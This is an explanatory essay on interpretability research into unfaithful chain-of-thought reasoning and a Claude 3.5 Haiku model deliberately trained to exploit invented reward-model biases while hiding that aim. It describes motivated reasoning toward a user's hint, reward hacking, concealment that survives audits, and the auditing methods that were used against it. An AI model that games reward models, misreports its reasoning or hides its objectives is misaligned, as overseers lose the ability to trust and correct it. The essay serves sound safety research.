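A general tendency to agree with users could still cause the motivated reasoning. The graph is not enough to tell, because the attention patterns are frozen and it doesn't show why the model attended to the hint. Lindsey and colleagues conjecture that features related to sycophancy or hint use may be involved, but they did not find such a mechanism.

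The model's use of the hint also has a more innocent explanation. If a model can't calculate the cosine, an answer that the user worked out by hand may be the best evidence it has, and dividing that answer by 5 is a good way to estimate the cosine. On this view, the model's only fault was presenting an estimate as a calculation. The square-root results fit this explanation, because the model overrode the hint when it could do the work itself. But they would also fit a model that agrees with users unless it has a clear reason not to.

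An impossible hint might help to show whether the model is using the hint as evidence or mainly trying to agree with the user. If the user claimed to have got 7, the cosine would have to be 1.4, which is above the maximum of 1. A model using the hint as evidence should reject it, while one mainly trying to agree might write down 1.4 anyway or introduce an error in another step. This test would cover only one kind of problem, so to show a common aim, researchers would also need to find the same features steering answers on unrelated subjects.

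### Classifying steps by the shape of their graphs

Lindsey and colleagues suggest that faithful and unfaithful reasoning may have distinct signatures inside the model, which a program could learn to recognise. Some kind of automation seems necessary because Anthropic estimates that understanding the circuits for a prompt of tens of words takes a few hours of work, and modern models' chains of thought can run to thousands.

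Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2026, first released in October 2025) tried this in *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* for a related distinction, between correct and incorrect reasoning steps. They used Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, an open Meta model with 8 billion parameters, and trained a separate transcoder for each layer. For each step in a chain of thought, they computed an attribution graph at the step's last token and pruned it.

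They then reduced the graph to summary numbers, such as how many features are active, how strongly, in which layers, how densely they are connected, and how long the shortest path is from the prompt to the output. None of these numbers describes what a feature stands for. A classifier made of many small decision trees learned to predict from them whether the step was correct.

The steps came from logical expressions made of "true" and "false", arithmetic with single-digit numbers, and GSM8K, a collection of math word problems. A larger Llama model labelled each step as correct or incorrect. A program also checked the logic and arithmetic steps, and the researchers kept only those where its result matched the Llama model's label.

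The scores below are AUROC values, which give the percent chance that the classifier rates a randomly chosen wrong step as more likely to be wrong than a randomly chosen right one. Guessing gives 50. The best competing method in each row used only the model's output scores.

| Task | Labelled steps | Share incorrect | Best competing method | Graph classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | 126,624 | 0.2% | 58.8 | 75.9 |
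| Arithmetic | 155,434 | 1.2% | 76.5 | 92.5 |
| Word problems | 8,737 | 6.6% | 62.6 | 70.2 |

The graphs contain information about errors that the output scores don't. But the classifier would be hard to use in practice, even on arithmetic, because errors are so rare. To catch 95 percent of the wrong arithmetic steps, it also has to flag 37 percent of the right ones. Among 10,000 steps, about 120 would be wrong, and the classifier would catch 114 while raising roughly 3,700 false alarms. On the word problems, it would have to flag about 80 percent of the correct steps to catch the same share of errors.

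The classifier also transferred poorly between tasks. After training on arithmetic alone, it scored 57.0 on the word problems, below the best competing method. After training on logic alone, it scored 44.4, worse than guessing. Training on all three kinds of problem together brought the word-problem score back to 70.6. The classifier seems to have learned what errors look like in each task rather than a general signature of faulty reasoning.

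Zhao and colleagues also used graphs to correct two individual errors. In one, the model was evaluating 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7) and multiplied 7 by 14 too early. They found a highly active multiplication feature in the last layer. When they set it to zero, the model added 7 to 14 instead and reached the correct answer, 147. This shows that the feature contributed to the wrong step. But a feature in the last layer acts directly on the choice of the next word, so suppressing it may have blocked the word "multiply" without correcting what caused the mistake in the order of operations.

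A step's correctness doesn't determine whether it is faithful. When Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, it got the right answer but gave a false account of how. When Llama multiplied 7 by 14 too early, it may have accurately reported its mistaken calculation. A perfect detector of wrong steps would therefore miss motivated reasoning whenever the user's hint happened to be right. Zhao and colleagues don't claim otherwise, and they describe their method as a scientific instrument that needs too much compute to be a practical checker.

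### Comparing the written reasoning with the graph

Shen, Tan and colleagues addressed faithfulness directly in *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (May 2026). Their method, CIE-Scorer, builds one representation of the written reasoning and another of the computation behind it, then measures how far apart they are. They also used Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and the transcoders that Zhao and colleagues had released.

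Tracing every token in a long chain of thought would take too much memory, so CIE-Scorer first selects a few tokens in each sentence. It discards tokens that the model was nearly certain to write. It then replaces each remaining token with an alternative, lets the model rewrite the rest of the sentence, and measures how much the meaning and the model's subsequent predictions change. The tokens that cause the largest changes go into a small attribution graph for the sentence, which a neural network compresses into a list of numbers. To represent the written sentence, CIE-Scorer averages the model's internal activations over it at one middle layer.

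Each chain of thought thus becomes two networks whose nodes are sentences. Links connect each sentence to the next and to later sentences with similar content. To compare the networks, the program matches the sentences in one with those in the other. For sentences i and j on the written side, matched with k and l on the computation side, the cost is

α (Aᵢⱼ − Bₖₗ)² + (1 − α) ‖xᵢ − yₖ‖²

Here A and B are the strengths of the links, x and y are the lists of numbers that represent the sentences, and α sets the balance between links and content. The program looks for the matching that gives the smallest total, which is the unfaithfulness score. Training lowers the score for examples that people have labelled faithful and raises it for examples they have labelled unfaithful.

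The labelled examples come from FaithCoT-Bench, a collection of chains of thought about logic, common misconceptions, algebra and biomedicine. Its annotators looked mainly for two problems. In post-hoc reasoning, the steps rationalise an answer that was already fixed, as in the cosine example. In spurious reasoning, the individual steps look sensible but don't properly connect the question to the answer.

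CIE-Scorer classified between 69 and 78 percent of the examples correctly, depending on the subject. Its accuracy was 69 percent on the logic questions and 78 percent on the questions about misconceptions, compared with 53 and 61 percent for a language model that judged only the text. Its advantage was much smaller on the F1 score, which combines the share of unfaithful examples a method catches with the share of the examples it flags that are actually unfaithful. There it led by 1.4 points on logic and 4.2 points on misconceptions. The results for algebra and biomedicine are harder to interpret because the results listed for algebra in one of the paper's tables are listed for biomedicine in another, and vice versa.

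Shen and colleagues also retrained Zhao and colleagues' classifier to detect unfaithfulness. It reached 68 percent accuracy on misconceptions and 63 percent on algebra, but ran out of memory on an 80-gigabyte GPU for the other two subjects. CIE-Scorer traced about two thirds fewer tokens and needed roughly half the memory. It transferred well between some subjects, but in most transfers to or from algebra, its F1 score was less than half of what it achieved when trained on the target subject.

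The labels limit what these numbers can mean. Annotators assigned them based on visible signs of unfaithfulness, without a record of the computation that produced each answer. The detector therefore learns to reproduce human judgements about text, with the help of internal evidence. If an unfaithful chain of thought is smooth enough to fool the annotators, the benchmark counts it as faithful, and training teaches CIE-Scorer to give it a low score. Yet an auditor would want to look inside the model in just such cases. In the cosine example, by contrast, the researchers could change the hint and watch the reasoning follow it, so they had evidence of unfaithfulness that didn't depend on how the text looked.

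Neither group tried its method on a frontier model. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct is a small model from 2024, and both methods need access to a model's weights and to transcoders trained for it.

A graph may not be necessary to determine something as specific as whether a hint influenced an answer. A probe, a small classifier trained to read one property from a model's activations, takes less compute. Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) trained probes on several families of language models that answered multiple-choice questions with a hint in the prompt. Their probes could predict motivated reasoning before the model had written the first word of its chain of thought. *Detecting Motivated Reasoning in the Internal Representations of Language Models* reports a related result for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with 7 billion parameters. Probes could consistently identify the hinted option from the model's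 internal state at the end of the chain of thought.

To train such a probe, however, researchers must know what they are looking for and collect examples of it. Lindsey and colleagues accept that simpler tools may be enough once someone has a hypothesis, but they think the main advantage of graphs is suggesting hypotheses nobody had thought of. The cosine example can't test that claim, because the hint's influence was the obvious hypothesis from the start.

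## How a concealed objective entered ordinary answers

In the cosine example, the model's target came from the user's hint and changed when the hint changed. Marks and colleagues built a model that learned its target in training, which also discouraged it from admitting this. Lindsey and colleagues summarise that work and use attribution graphs of the model to study how its hidden objective affects its answers to ordinary questions.

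### Making the hidden-objective model

Marks and colleagues gave a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku the aim of exploiting biases in reward models. They invented the biases and a fictional world in which researchers at Oxford University had discovered them. In this world, reward models overrate recipes that include chocolate, even where it doesn't belong. They also overrate poems with an extra verse about the poem itself, answers about law that remind the user to call 911 (the American emergency number), and political discussions that encourage the user to vote. The biases are unrelated to one another and deliberately odd.

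Marks and colleagues first taught the model about the biases by training it on fictional documents that referred to the Oxford study and its consequences. The model learned to predict the next token, as in the initial pre-training phase, and none of the documents were formatted as conversations between a user and an assistant. At this point the model had been trained on the claim that reward models favor chocolate in recipes, but it had not been rewarded for acting on this information.

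In the second stage, Marks and colleagues split the biases into two groups. For the "train" biases, which included chocolate and voting, they trained the model on example answers that exploited the bias, then strengthened the behaviour with reinforcement learning, which makes high-scoring answers more likely. They held out the "test" biases, which included the extra verse and the 9-1-1 reminder. The model had been trained on documents describing these biases, but no part of its training directly rewarded it for acting on them.

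During the second stage, training also penalised the model for mentioning RM biases, so it doesn't reveal its motives when asked. Because the penalty depended only on what the model wrote, a model could avoid it by no longer mentioning the biases while still using information about them to choose its answers.

### Why the held-out biases matter

Marks and colleagues found that the model exploited the held-out biases more often as the second stage went on. Separate habits, like the parsley garnish in the earlier example, could explain why it exploited the train biases, but not this increase. The researchers never trained it to write verses about its own poems, but it did so more often as they trained it to do other things on the list. A chocolate recommendation and a verse about a poem have little in common except that, according to the fictional study, reward models rate both highly. Rewarding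 one seems to have strengthened something that also produces the other.

The first stage alone might have taught the model to write some of these verses, because a model can pick up behaviour from documents that describe how AI systems behave. But this can't easily explain the further increase in the second stage, when the model was being rewarded for different behaviours.

The model also became more likely to exploit new biases that the researchers described in the prompt. It couldn't have memorised responses to these, so to exploit one it had to work out from the description what kind of answer reward models would prefer. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that the model follows a general strategy of pleasing reward models, although a general tendency to behave as the documents say AI systems behave would produce much the same results.

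If one mechanism produces the extra verse, the 9-1-1 reminder and the chocolate, some of the same features should appear in the attribution graphs for all three. If these are separate habits, the graph for a recipe should contain features for food and the graph for a poem should contain features for poetry, but the two would not be expected to share features related to reward models.

### A transcoder that had seen no conversations

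The second stage changed the model's weights, so the researchers trained a new cross-layer transcoder (CLT) for the hidden-objective model. It had 10 million features, a third as many as the one for the ordinary Claude 3.5 Haiku. The only other change in method was that they trained it on pre-training data alone. This data included the fictional documents about RM biases but no text in conversation format, so it excluded the examples that had taught the model to exploit the biases.

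The model went through both stages of its training before the CLT's training began. The CLT then learned to predict the outputs of the finished model's MLPs while the model processed pre-training text. Its features can therefore pick up changes that the second stage made to the model, as long as those changes also affect how the model processes ordinary text, but they can't have specialised in conversations.

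Training the CLT only on documents makes it easier to interpret a feature that is active in conversations. If the CLT had also learned from conversations, a feature active in all of them might be little more than a detector of the conversation format. A feature learned only from documents gets its meaning from those documents. If it becomes active in a conversation, the model's residual stream there must contain something similar to what it contains when the model reads about RM biases.

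CLTs tend to be less accurate on text unlike their training data, so with this choice the error nodes probably account for more of the computation in a conversation. This CLT also had many examples from which to learn a feature for the concept, because its training data included documents that spelled out the biases. An auditor might not have such documents.

### A feature that was active in every conversation

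Lindsey and colleagues found a feature that, in pre-training text, is active almost exclusively in passages that mention the fictional Oxford study or the biases described in it. They label it as representing the concept of reward model (RM) biases.

They then gave the model each of 100 short questions and statements in two forms. In one, the text appeared as the user's turn in a conversation, followed by the label that introduces the Assistant's answer. In the other, the text appeared alone. The feature was active in all 100 formatted prompts and in only one unformatted prompt, "Write a poem about a rainy day in Paris", which happens to relate to one of the biases.

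Both sets used the same questions, so the difference must come from the format. The researchers had assumed the model would represent its goal only where it was relevant, and were surprised to find the feature active regardless of the topic. The concealment training had stopped the model from writing about RM biases but had evidently not removed the concept from its internal state.

The counts show how often the feature was active but not how strongly. The prompts were all short, so we can't tell whether the feature stays active through a long conversation. The counts also don't show that the feature has any effect, since many features are active on any prompt and most of them have little to do with what is distinctive about the answer.

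Lindsey and colleagues found five more features that seemed related to RM biases. These were harder to interpret from the texts that activated them most strongly, so the researchers used three kinds of evidence to identify them. First, the features directly made words related to particular biases more likely, including words about voting and civic engagement, safe drinking water, calling 9-1-1, and the populations of countries. Second, some of the texts that activated them most strongly mentioned RM biases. Third, they received strong input from the main RM-bias feature in the attribution graphs.

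| Feature | Active with conversation format | Active without it |
|---|---|---|
| Main RM-bias feature | 100 of 100 | 1 of 100 |
| Further feature 1 | 100 of 100 | 0 of 100 |
| Further feature 2 | 19 of 100 | 1 of 100 |
| Further feature 3 | 68 of 100 | 0 of 100 |
| Further feature 4 | 92 of 100 | 0 of 100 |
| Further feature 5 | 100 of 100 | 3 of 100 |

The five further features don't independently confirm the result for the main one. The researchers selected them partly because the main feature drives them, so we would expect them to be active in many of the same places. The table does show that they vary. The second feature is active in only about a fifth of conversations, so it probably depends on the topic as well as the format.

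### The verse after the poem

The researchers traced three answers, starting with one that exploits a held-out bias. A user asks for a one-line poem. The model writes a line about roses and violets, leaves a blank line, and continues with "And now, a rhyme about this task divine", followed by a short verse about writing the poem. Given this request repeatedly, the model added a verse like this about 85 percent of the time.

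An attribution graph explains one token, so the researchers had to choose which one to trace. They chose the "And" that begins the extra verse. By then the model has done what the user asked and could stop, so the graph for "And" should show why it continues.

The path begins with the labels that mark the user's and the Assistant's turns. These labels activate features related to humans, assistants and AI, which supply most of the input to the RM-bias features. Separately, the request for a poem activates poetry features. The RM-bias and poetry features together activate several groups of features for adding something to a text that seems finished, and two of these groups make "And now" more likely. In the simplified diagram, one group is labelled "concluding note / addendum" and another "rhyming and self-reference".

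The RM-bias features are active in every conversation, but the topic determines which behaviour results. As an invented example, suppose that a feature for concluding notes has a threshold of 3, and that the RM-bias features and the poetry features each add 2 to its input when they are active. In a conversation about poetry, its input is 4, so it activates. In a conversation about train times, only the RM-bias features contribute, so it stays inactive. It also stays inactive when the model reads a poem in a book, because only the poetry features contribute.

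To test the graph, Lindsey and colleagues set the RM-bias features to −10 times their original activation in the hidden-objective model. The probability of a verse about the poem fell from about 48 percent to about 12 percent, and the features for concluding notes became inactive. Before the intervention, the most likely next token was "And", at 32 percent. Afterward, it was the token that opens the user's next turn, which in effect ends the answer and whose probability rose from 23 to 73 percent.

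The starting value of 48 percent is much lower than the 85 percent given earlier, probably because the two figures measure different things. The 85 percent seems to cover complete answers, in which the model writes a new poem each time, whereas the intervention starts from a fixed point after this particular poem.

With the RM-bias features pushed down, the model usually gave the poem and stopped, as we would expect if those features were part of the reason it otherwise went on. This makes the test fairly informative, because the probability didn't just move from "And" to random words.

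It is harder to tell how much the extra verse normally depends on the RM-bias features. Moving the features from 1 to −10 times their original activation is a change of 11 units, while removing them would be a change of one. If each unit reduced the odds of a verse by the same proportion, removing the features would lower its probability only from 48 to about 44 percent. But the effect may be uneven. In the invented example, the concluding-note feature falls below its threshold as soon as the RM-bias features reach zero, so pushing them further makes no difference. Removing the features could therefore have a small effect or cause close to the full drop, and an experiment that set them to zero would help distinguish these possibilities.

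### Law schools, 9-1-1 and voting

In the second example, a user asks for some top law schools. The model lists five and adds a sentence about their programmes and job placement rates. Then, in a new paragraph, it tells the user to call 9-1-1 if they ever witness a crime, although the question had nothing to do with crime or emergencies.

The reminder exploits another held-out bias, but the answer can end in other ways. The researchers sampled 50 continuations from the start of the new paragraph. The model mentioned calling 9-1-1 in 21 of them (42 percent) and encouraged the user to vote in 28 (56 percent), so all but one contained irrelevant civic advice.

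Encouraging people to vote was one of the rewarded behaviours, but the documents connect that bias with political discussions. A list of law schools is close to a political discussion but isn't one, so the model has apparently extended the behaviour somewhat beyond the setting described in the fictional study.

Lindsey and colleagues traced the first word of the new paragraph, where the model changes the subject. As in the poem, features for the conversation format activate the RM-bias features. The words of the question and the list activate features for law. Together, the RM-bias and law features activate features that promote openings such as "remember" and "by the way". They also activate two groups of features for the two kinds of advice, one for reporting crimes or emergencies to the authorities and one for voting and civic engagement.

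The researchers again set the RM-bias features to −10 times their original activation and sampled 50 continuations. Mentions of 9-1-1 fell from 42 to 6 percent, and encouragement to vote fell from 56 percent to zero. The number of continuations with either kind of advice fell from 49 to three, a drop that chance could not plausibly explain. The exact rates are still uncertain with samples of this size. For example, a true rate of 6 percent would produce no mentions in about one in 20 samples of 50.

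This experiment adds to the poem experiment because the same intervention suppressed both a rewarded behaviour and a held-out one. If the model encouraged voting out of habit and mentioned 9-1-1 for a separate reason, there would be no obvious reason for both to depend on the same features.

The researchers identified some of the five further features by their tendency to promote words about voting and 9-1-1. If they included these in the group they pushed down, part of the effect is unsurprising, because a feature that normally makes "vote" more likely will make it less likely when its activation is negative. The poem experiment is less open to this objection, since the kinds of words used to identify the features have nothing to do with verse.

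After the intervention, the model probably still added a closing remark after the list in many cases, though usually not one about 9-1-1 or voting. The token that ends the answer had a probability of only 22 percent, about the same as the word "It", at 21 percent. The probability of "Remember" fell from 32 to 8.5 percent. The intervention therefore seems to have affected the content of the remark more than the model's tendency to make one.

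### Chocolate in the soup

In the third example, a user asks for the best ingredient for a soup and wants a one-word answer. The model answers "Chocolate". Chocolate in recipes was a train bias, so training had directly rewarded this kind of answer.

The graph again contains a path from the conversation format to the RM-bias features. From there, one branch leads directly to "Chocolate" and another goes through features for baking ingredients. But Lindsey and colleagues describe this path as quite weak. Several paths that don't depend on the RM-bias features contribute more.

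The stronger pathways run through features that are active in recipes without chocolate, such as those for herbs and aromatic ingredients. We would expect these features to promote words such as "garlic" or "thyme" in an ordinary model, but in the hidden-objective model they also directly promote "Chocolate". The researchers infer that the second stage of training created this direct link, the "hardwired" bias mentioned at the start.

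It makes sense that a rewarded behaviour would acquire such a shortcut. When the model mentioned chocolate in a recipe, training could strengthen any connection that made the word more likely, even one unrelated to reward models. A direct link from cooking to chocolate would earn the same reward. A held-out behaviour was never itself rewarded, so a separate link had less opportunity to form.

The weaker path still influenced the answer. When the researchers set the RM-bias features to negative values, the model's answer changed from "Chocolate" to "vegetables". Before the intervention, "Chocolate" had a probability of 49 percent and "Vegetables" 11 percent.

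This is consistent with the finding that the path is weak. "Chocolate" had a probability of 49 percent and "Vegetables" 11 percent, so the score of "Chocolate" was higher by ln(49/11), or about 1.5. Suppose the RM-bias features supplied 0.4 of this lead, a number invented for illustration. Setting them to zero would leave "Chocolate" ahead by 1.1. Setting them to −3 times their original activation would lower the lead by four times 0.4, or 1.6, and put "Vegetables" slightly ahead. Strongly inverting features that contribute little can therefore change the answer even when removing them would not.

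The steering experiment confirms that the RM-bias features can affect the answer, but the graph better shows how much they contribute. An investigator who had looked only for the influence of RM biases could have changed the answer to "vegetables" and concluded that the planted aim explained the chocolate. Lindsey and colleagues argue in favour of attribution graphs because a graph may show several mechanisms at once, whereas researchers who test for one mechanism and find it can easily overlook another.

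The example also makes it harder to explain the hidden-objective model's behavior by habits alone or by an aim alone. The verse and the 9-1-1 reminder were not directly rewarded, and both depend at least partly on the RM-bias features. Chocolate was rewarded and depends mostly on a habit. Encouragement to vote doesn't fit this pattern. It was rewarded too, but it disappeared from all 50 samples when the researchers suppressed the RM-bias features. Perhaps the direct link for voting depends on a political topic and is weak or absent when the user asks about law schools.

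### The aim as part of the Assistant

Lindsey and colleagues interpret these results as showing that the concept of RM biases has become part of the model's Assistant character, the role it takes in conversations with users. According to the researchers, the concept is active whenever the model writes in that role, and details of the conversation determine whether and how it affects the answer.

"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" describes the model as "thinking" about the reward model (RM) biases all the time when acting as the Assistant, and puts "thinking" in quotation marks. The measurements are more modest. Features for the conversation format have direct positive connections to the RM-bias features, at least one RM-bias feature was active in every conversation tested, and suppressing the group made several biased answers less likely. These results don't require anything like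 conscious attention to a goal.

The researchers think the second stage of training most likely tied RM biases to the Assistant because this was the simplest mechanism available, which would explain why the features are active everywhere. The rewarded answers all occurred in conversations. A mechanism that activated the concept only when a bias was relevant would first have to detect every such situation. It is simpler to activate the concept in every conversation and let features for poetry, law or cooking select the behaviour. Activating it in a conversation about train times has no effect, so the model is not penalised for it.

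Ordinary fine-tuning appears to have produced similar arrangements in Claude 3.5 Haiku. When a user asks which sport Michael Batkin, an invented person, plays, the model says it can't find any record of him. In the graph for this answer, features that are active in almost any conversation directly activate features for being unable to answer. Declining is therefore the default, and features for familiar people, such as Michael Jordan, have to suppress it before the model gives an answer. When Lindsey and colleagues artificially activated features for known answers in the Batkin prompt, the model named a sport, most often chess. They also found features for harmful requests. These features are active mainly in conversations and combine many specific kinds of harmful content the model learned about in pre-training.

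These comparisons make the explanation more plausible because they suggest that fine-tuning often gives the Assistant a general disposition, which the context then triggers or suppresses. They also show that a feature can be active in every conversation without being part of a hidden goal. For example, developers want the Assistant to be reluctant to make things up about people it doesn't recognize.

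The researchers infer the origin of the connection, which may instead have come from the first stage of training. The fictional documents are about AI systems and the reward models used to train them, so a model trained on them might already associate RM biases with any text involving an AI assistant. The graphs also fit this explanation, because the features that activate the RM-bias features represent AI as well as the conversation format. Running the same 200 prompts through the model from the end of the first stage would help distinguish these explanations. If the main RM-bias feature was already active in most conversations, its constant activity would come from the documents, and the rewards would have added only the connections from that feature to the extra verse, the civic advice and the chocolate.

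The researchers suggest that auditors could try to find a model's most ingrained characteristics by looking for features that are bound to the conversation format in this way. Comparing formatted and unformatted prompts is useful for this because auditors don't have to guess what the characteristics are. They would still have to interpret every feature the comparison turned up. Researchers who rebuilt a similar model from Llama 3.3 70B, in work that Anthropic published, found a relevant feature but were unsure whether it would have helped an auditing team.

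## Whether the graphs show a goal, and whether an auditor would have found it

The results from the hidden-objective model support an argument that it pursues a general aim. The argument has four premises:

1. The RM-bias features stand for reward-model biases.
2. They are active whenever the model answers as the Assistant.
3. They help cause the biased answers.
4. The model also exploits biases that training never rewarded it for exploiting.

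The conclusion is that the model has a general aim of pleasing reward models, not just a collection of odd habits. The four premises don't guarantee this, even if they are all true. The claim is that such an aim explains them best, so the argument also depends on how good the other explanations are.

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein et al., 2025) says that a model has an objective if it behaves consistently with pursuing it in a wide variety of settings, including ones it didn't encounter in training. This definition doesn't require the model to represent the objective internally, so behavioural tests could establish the objective without anyone looking inside the model. Attribution graphs could also explain how the objective affects a particular answer, and provide evidence that dissimilar answers share an internal cause.

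### Testing the premises

The main feature's label rests on example texts, almost all of which discuss the fictional Oxford study. These texts mention reward models, flaws in AI systems and strange behaviour by AI systems together, so a feature for any of these ideas would have much the same examples. Some evidence fits a broader label. Marks and colleagues also found RM-bias features when they studied the model with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), the kind of network that Bricken and colleagues used to split activations into features. When the model read "The assistant has some weird behaviors", one of the RM-bias features was at one point the seventh most active of a million, although the sentence doesn't mention reward models.

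The best reply is that the documents describe reward models as the cause of strange AI behaviour, so a model trained on them might well represent reward model biases whenever it reads about such behaviour. Researchers could test this with texts in which the behaviour has another cause, such as a report on a chatbot whose odd answers came from a hacked database. If the feature were just as active there, the broader label would fit better.

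The five further features were harder to interpret, but the argument doesn't depend entirely on labels. Even if nobody had named any of the features, the experiments would still show that suppressing one group of them makes the model less likely to add an extra verse, a 9-1-1 reminder or encouragement to vote. We would have no reason, though, to connect the common cause to reward models.

A feature that is always active can't by itself explain when a behaviour appears. That depends on topic features, such as those for poetry. The RM-bias features might still explain why this model adds the verse when other models with poetry features don't. But when Marks and colleagues examined the token that opens the Assistant's turn in 100 ordinary chats, they found 83 SAE features active in more than 90 of them. Only two of these were RM-bias features, active in 96 and 91 of the chats. Constant activity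 is therefore weak evidence unless the features also affect the answers.

The inhibition experiments suggest that the six features help cause the biased answers, although some extra verses and 9-1-1 reminders survived. One possible explanation is that the transcoder captures only part of the computation, so the six features may be only part of how the model represents RM biases, and the rest may produce the surviving behaviour. This is plausible, but the same explanation could be given for almost any behaviour that survived. The surviving behaviour could also come from habits that don't involve RM biases, as most of the push toward chocolate does. The premise says only that the features help cause the biased answers, so these results don't refute it, but they do limit how much of the behaviour the aim explains.

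The SAE gave a more awkward result. When Marks and colleagues changed the activations of its RM-bias features, the effects were sometimes strong but in the wrong direction, so that activating the features made the biased text less likely. The researchers don't know why. The transcoder features had the expected effect in the experiments by Lindsey and colleagues, and since the two groups used different features and methods, their results don't contradict each other outright. But a useful control would be to suppress other constantly active features equally strongly. If that also removed the extra verse, its disappearance would be weaker evidence about RM biases.

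The evidence that the behaviour extends to unrewarded biases is stronger. The fictional study lists 52 biases, and the second stage of training rewarded the model for exploiting 47 of them. Marks and colleagues found that the model exploited the other five more often after that stage. Before it, the model exploited them only about as often as the original Claude 3.5 Haiku did, so the documents alone don't explain the rise. The rewards alone don't explain it either, because models that skipped the documents but had the rest of the training exploited the biases much less. The researchers got similar results when they held out two other sets of five biases.

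### An aim or a set of linked habits

A set of habits that share one feature would produce much of the same data as a goal would. In the documents, all 52 biases come from the same study, so the model may have learned a single concept with weak links to 52 behaviours. Rewarding 47 of them could strengthen the link from the Assistant to this concept. The concept would then be active in every conversation and would promote all 52 behaviours, including the five that training never rewarded. Suppressing the concept's features would weaken all of these behaviours. A model trained without the documents would lack the links, which fits the finding that such models showed less of the behaviour.

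This mechanism relies on a fixed list. A model with a goal should also adapt to new information about how to achieve it, so a model that aims for high scores from reward models should change its answers when it learns that they reward something else.

Marks and colleagues tested this by giving the model several news articles, one of which reported a newly discovered bias, such as reward models preferring answers with code blocks, even unnecessary ones. They then asked about a different article and checked whether the answer contained an unnecessary code block. A merely suggestible model might also include one, so other versions of the article attributed the bias to mathematicians, academic reviewers or other groups. The researchers measured how much more often the model exploited a bias attributed to reward models than one attributed to another group.

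The difference was close to zero in the original Claude 3.5 Haiku and after training on the documents, then rose during the second stage. Sheshadri and colleagues put the rise at 11 percentage points. This is modest, but 52 fixed habits wouldn't produce it, because code blocks weren't on the list. When Sheshadri and colleagues repeated the test on their replication in Llama 3.3 70B, the increase was small and the confidence intervals largely overlapped. A general aim therefore probably explains the Claude results better than linked habits do, but the two explain the Llama results about equally well.

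The attribution graphs don't settle whether the model has a goal, because all three traced answers exploit biases on the list. Each graph also covers only one prompt. In a joint review published on Neuronpedia, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues from five organisations compare attribution graphs to "execution traces", which show how a model handled one input, not its general method. A goal is general, so evidence for it has to come from comparing many graphs or from experiments that cover many prompts.

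One such experiment would combine the news articles with inhibition. Researchers would describe a new bias in the prompt, attribute it to reward models in one version and to mathematicians in another, and suppress the RM-bias features in both. If the aim works through these features, the model should stop favouring the reward-model version and respond to the mathematicians' version about as before. If the features only link the 52 listed behaviours, suppressing them should make little difference in either version.

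Another experiment would need no access to the model's internals. The prompt could include an article reporting that developers had fixed their reward models, which now give lower scores to poems with an extra verse. The model should then stop adding the verse if it aims to please reward models, and keep adding it if the verse is only a habit. In both cases it would probably still add chocolate to soup, because that behavior depends mostly on a separate path. If the model kept adding the verse, this wouldn't quite rule out a goal, since one article may influence it less than the thousands of documents it was trained on.

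### Finding an aim that nobody has described

Lindsey and colleagues knew which goal they were looking for. They traced answers that showed it, and they had trained their transcoder on the documents that describe it. Their experiments therefore confirm a hypothesis they already had.

An auditor without that knowledge would first need to notice an answer worth tracing, which might be easy because an unrequested verse and advice about calling 9-1-1 are strange. The auditor would then have to pick a token near where the answer changes course, find the relevant features among the others in the graph, and work out what they represent. With this transcoder, the last step would also be easy once the auditor opened the right feature, because its example texts describe the biases in plain English.

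Marks and colleagues ran a blind test on the hidden-objective model, using SAEs instead of attribution graphs. They gave the model to four teams who knew nothing about its objective. The teams had to explain why the model adds verses about its own poems and list other behaviours with the same cause. To succeed, a team had to attribute the behaviour to RM biases and identify more than 90 percent of them. Three teams received the model's weights and a sample of its training data, in which one document in 10,000 was about the biases.

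| Team | Access | How the team found the objective | Researcher-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weights, training data, SAEs | An active RM-bias feature led to the documents | 1.5 |
| 2 | Weights, training data, SAEs | Prefilled answers and SAE features led to the documents | 31 |
| 3 | Weights and training data, no SAEs | Prefilled answers suggested keywords to search for | 10 |
| 4 | Conversation with the model only | Did not find it | More than 70 |

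In a prefilled answer, the auditor writes the opening words and the model continues. Team 3, for example, began answers with what looked like private notes about what the model should not mention. Some continuations mentioned reward models and an Oxford study.

The fastest team used SAEs. One member gave the model the sentence "The assistant is an AI model that exhibits potentially concerning behaviors", looked through the active features and found one whose example texts were the fictional documents. But when Marks and colleagues later ran the same sentence through a semantic search, one of the documents was the 20th result. For this team, the SAE was mainly a convenient way to search the training data. In other cases it worked better than search, such as when it picked out RM-bias features from an ordinary chat in which nobody mentioned AI flaws. The researchers concluded that interpretability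 can in principle help an audit, but that their game did not clearly measure how much.

Team 4's failure also bears on the difference between habits and aims. The team noticed some of the odd behaviours but couldn't rule out that developers had trained the model to do each of them. The training data would have helped, because it contained no examples of the model adding a verse to a poem. In this case, an auditor could learn more from the data than from the model's activations about whether the verse was a trained habit.

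The researchers also searched for features active on the token that opens the Assistant's turn, which is close to the method Lindsey and colleagues suggest for finding ingrained characteristics. They found the 83 features this way, two of them about RM biases. An auditor could read the examples for 83 features in an afternoon or two, so the method looks practical. But the researchers thought of it only after they had seen an RM-bias feature active on that token, and the features were easy to recognise because the SAE's training data included the documents.

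### The replication in Llama

The replication by Sheshadri and colleagues comes closer to the position of an auditor without the documents. They first trained Llama 3.3 70B on the same fictional documents. They then used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to make one answer in a pair more likely relative to the other. For each prompt, they sampled several answers, counted how many biases each one exploited, and paired the two that exploited the most with the two that exploited the fewest. They held out five biases and removed any data to which these seemed to apply. Finally, they used DPO again to make answers that concealed the objective more likely.

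The second stage increased exploitation of both the rewarded biases and the held-out ones. When the researchers instead trained the model only on the high-scoring answers, it exploited the rewarded biases more but the held-out ones less than before. They suspect that their filter missed some answers that could have exploited a held-out bias but didn't, and that the model learned from these not to exploit it. So with the same documents and much the same data, whether the behaviour generalised depended on the training method.

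After the third stage of training, the model concealed its biases even when the researchers told an automated questioner about them or let the questioner prefill the model's answers. The researchers also tried two techniques that had worked on the Claude model: having the model write the user's next message, and having it continue a third-person text about the assistant. Marks and colleagues had found information about RM biases in 1.2 and 11.4 percent of these outputs, respectively. In Llama, the rates fell to nearly zero after the concealment training.

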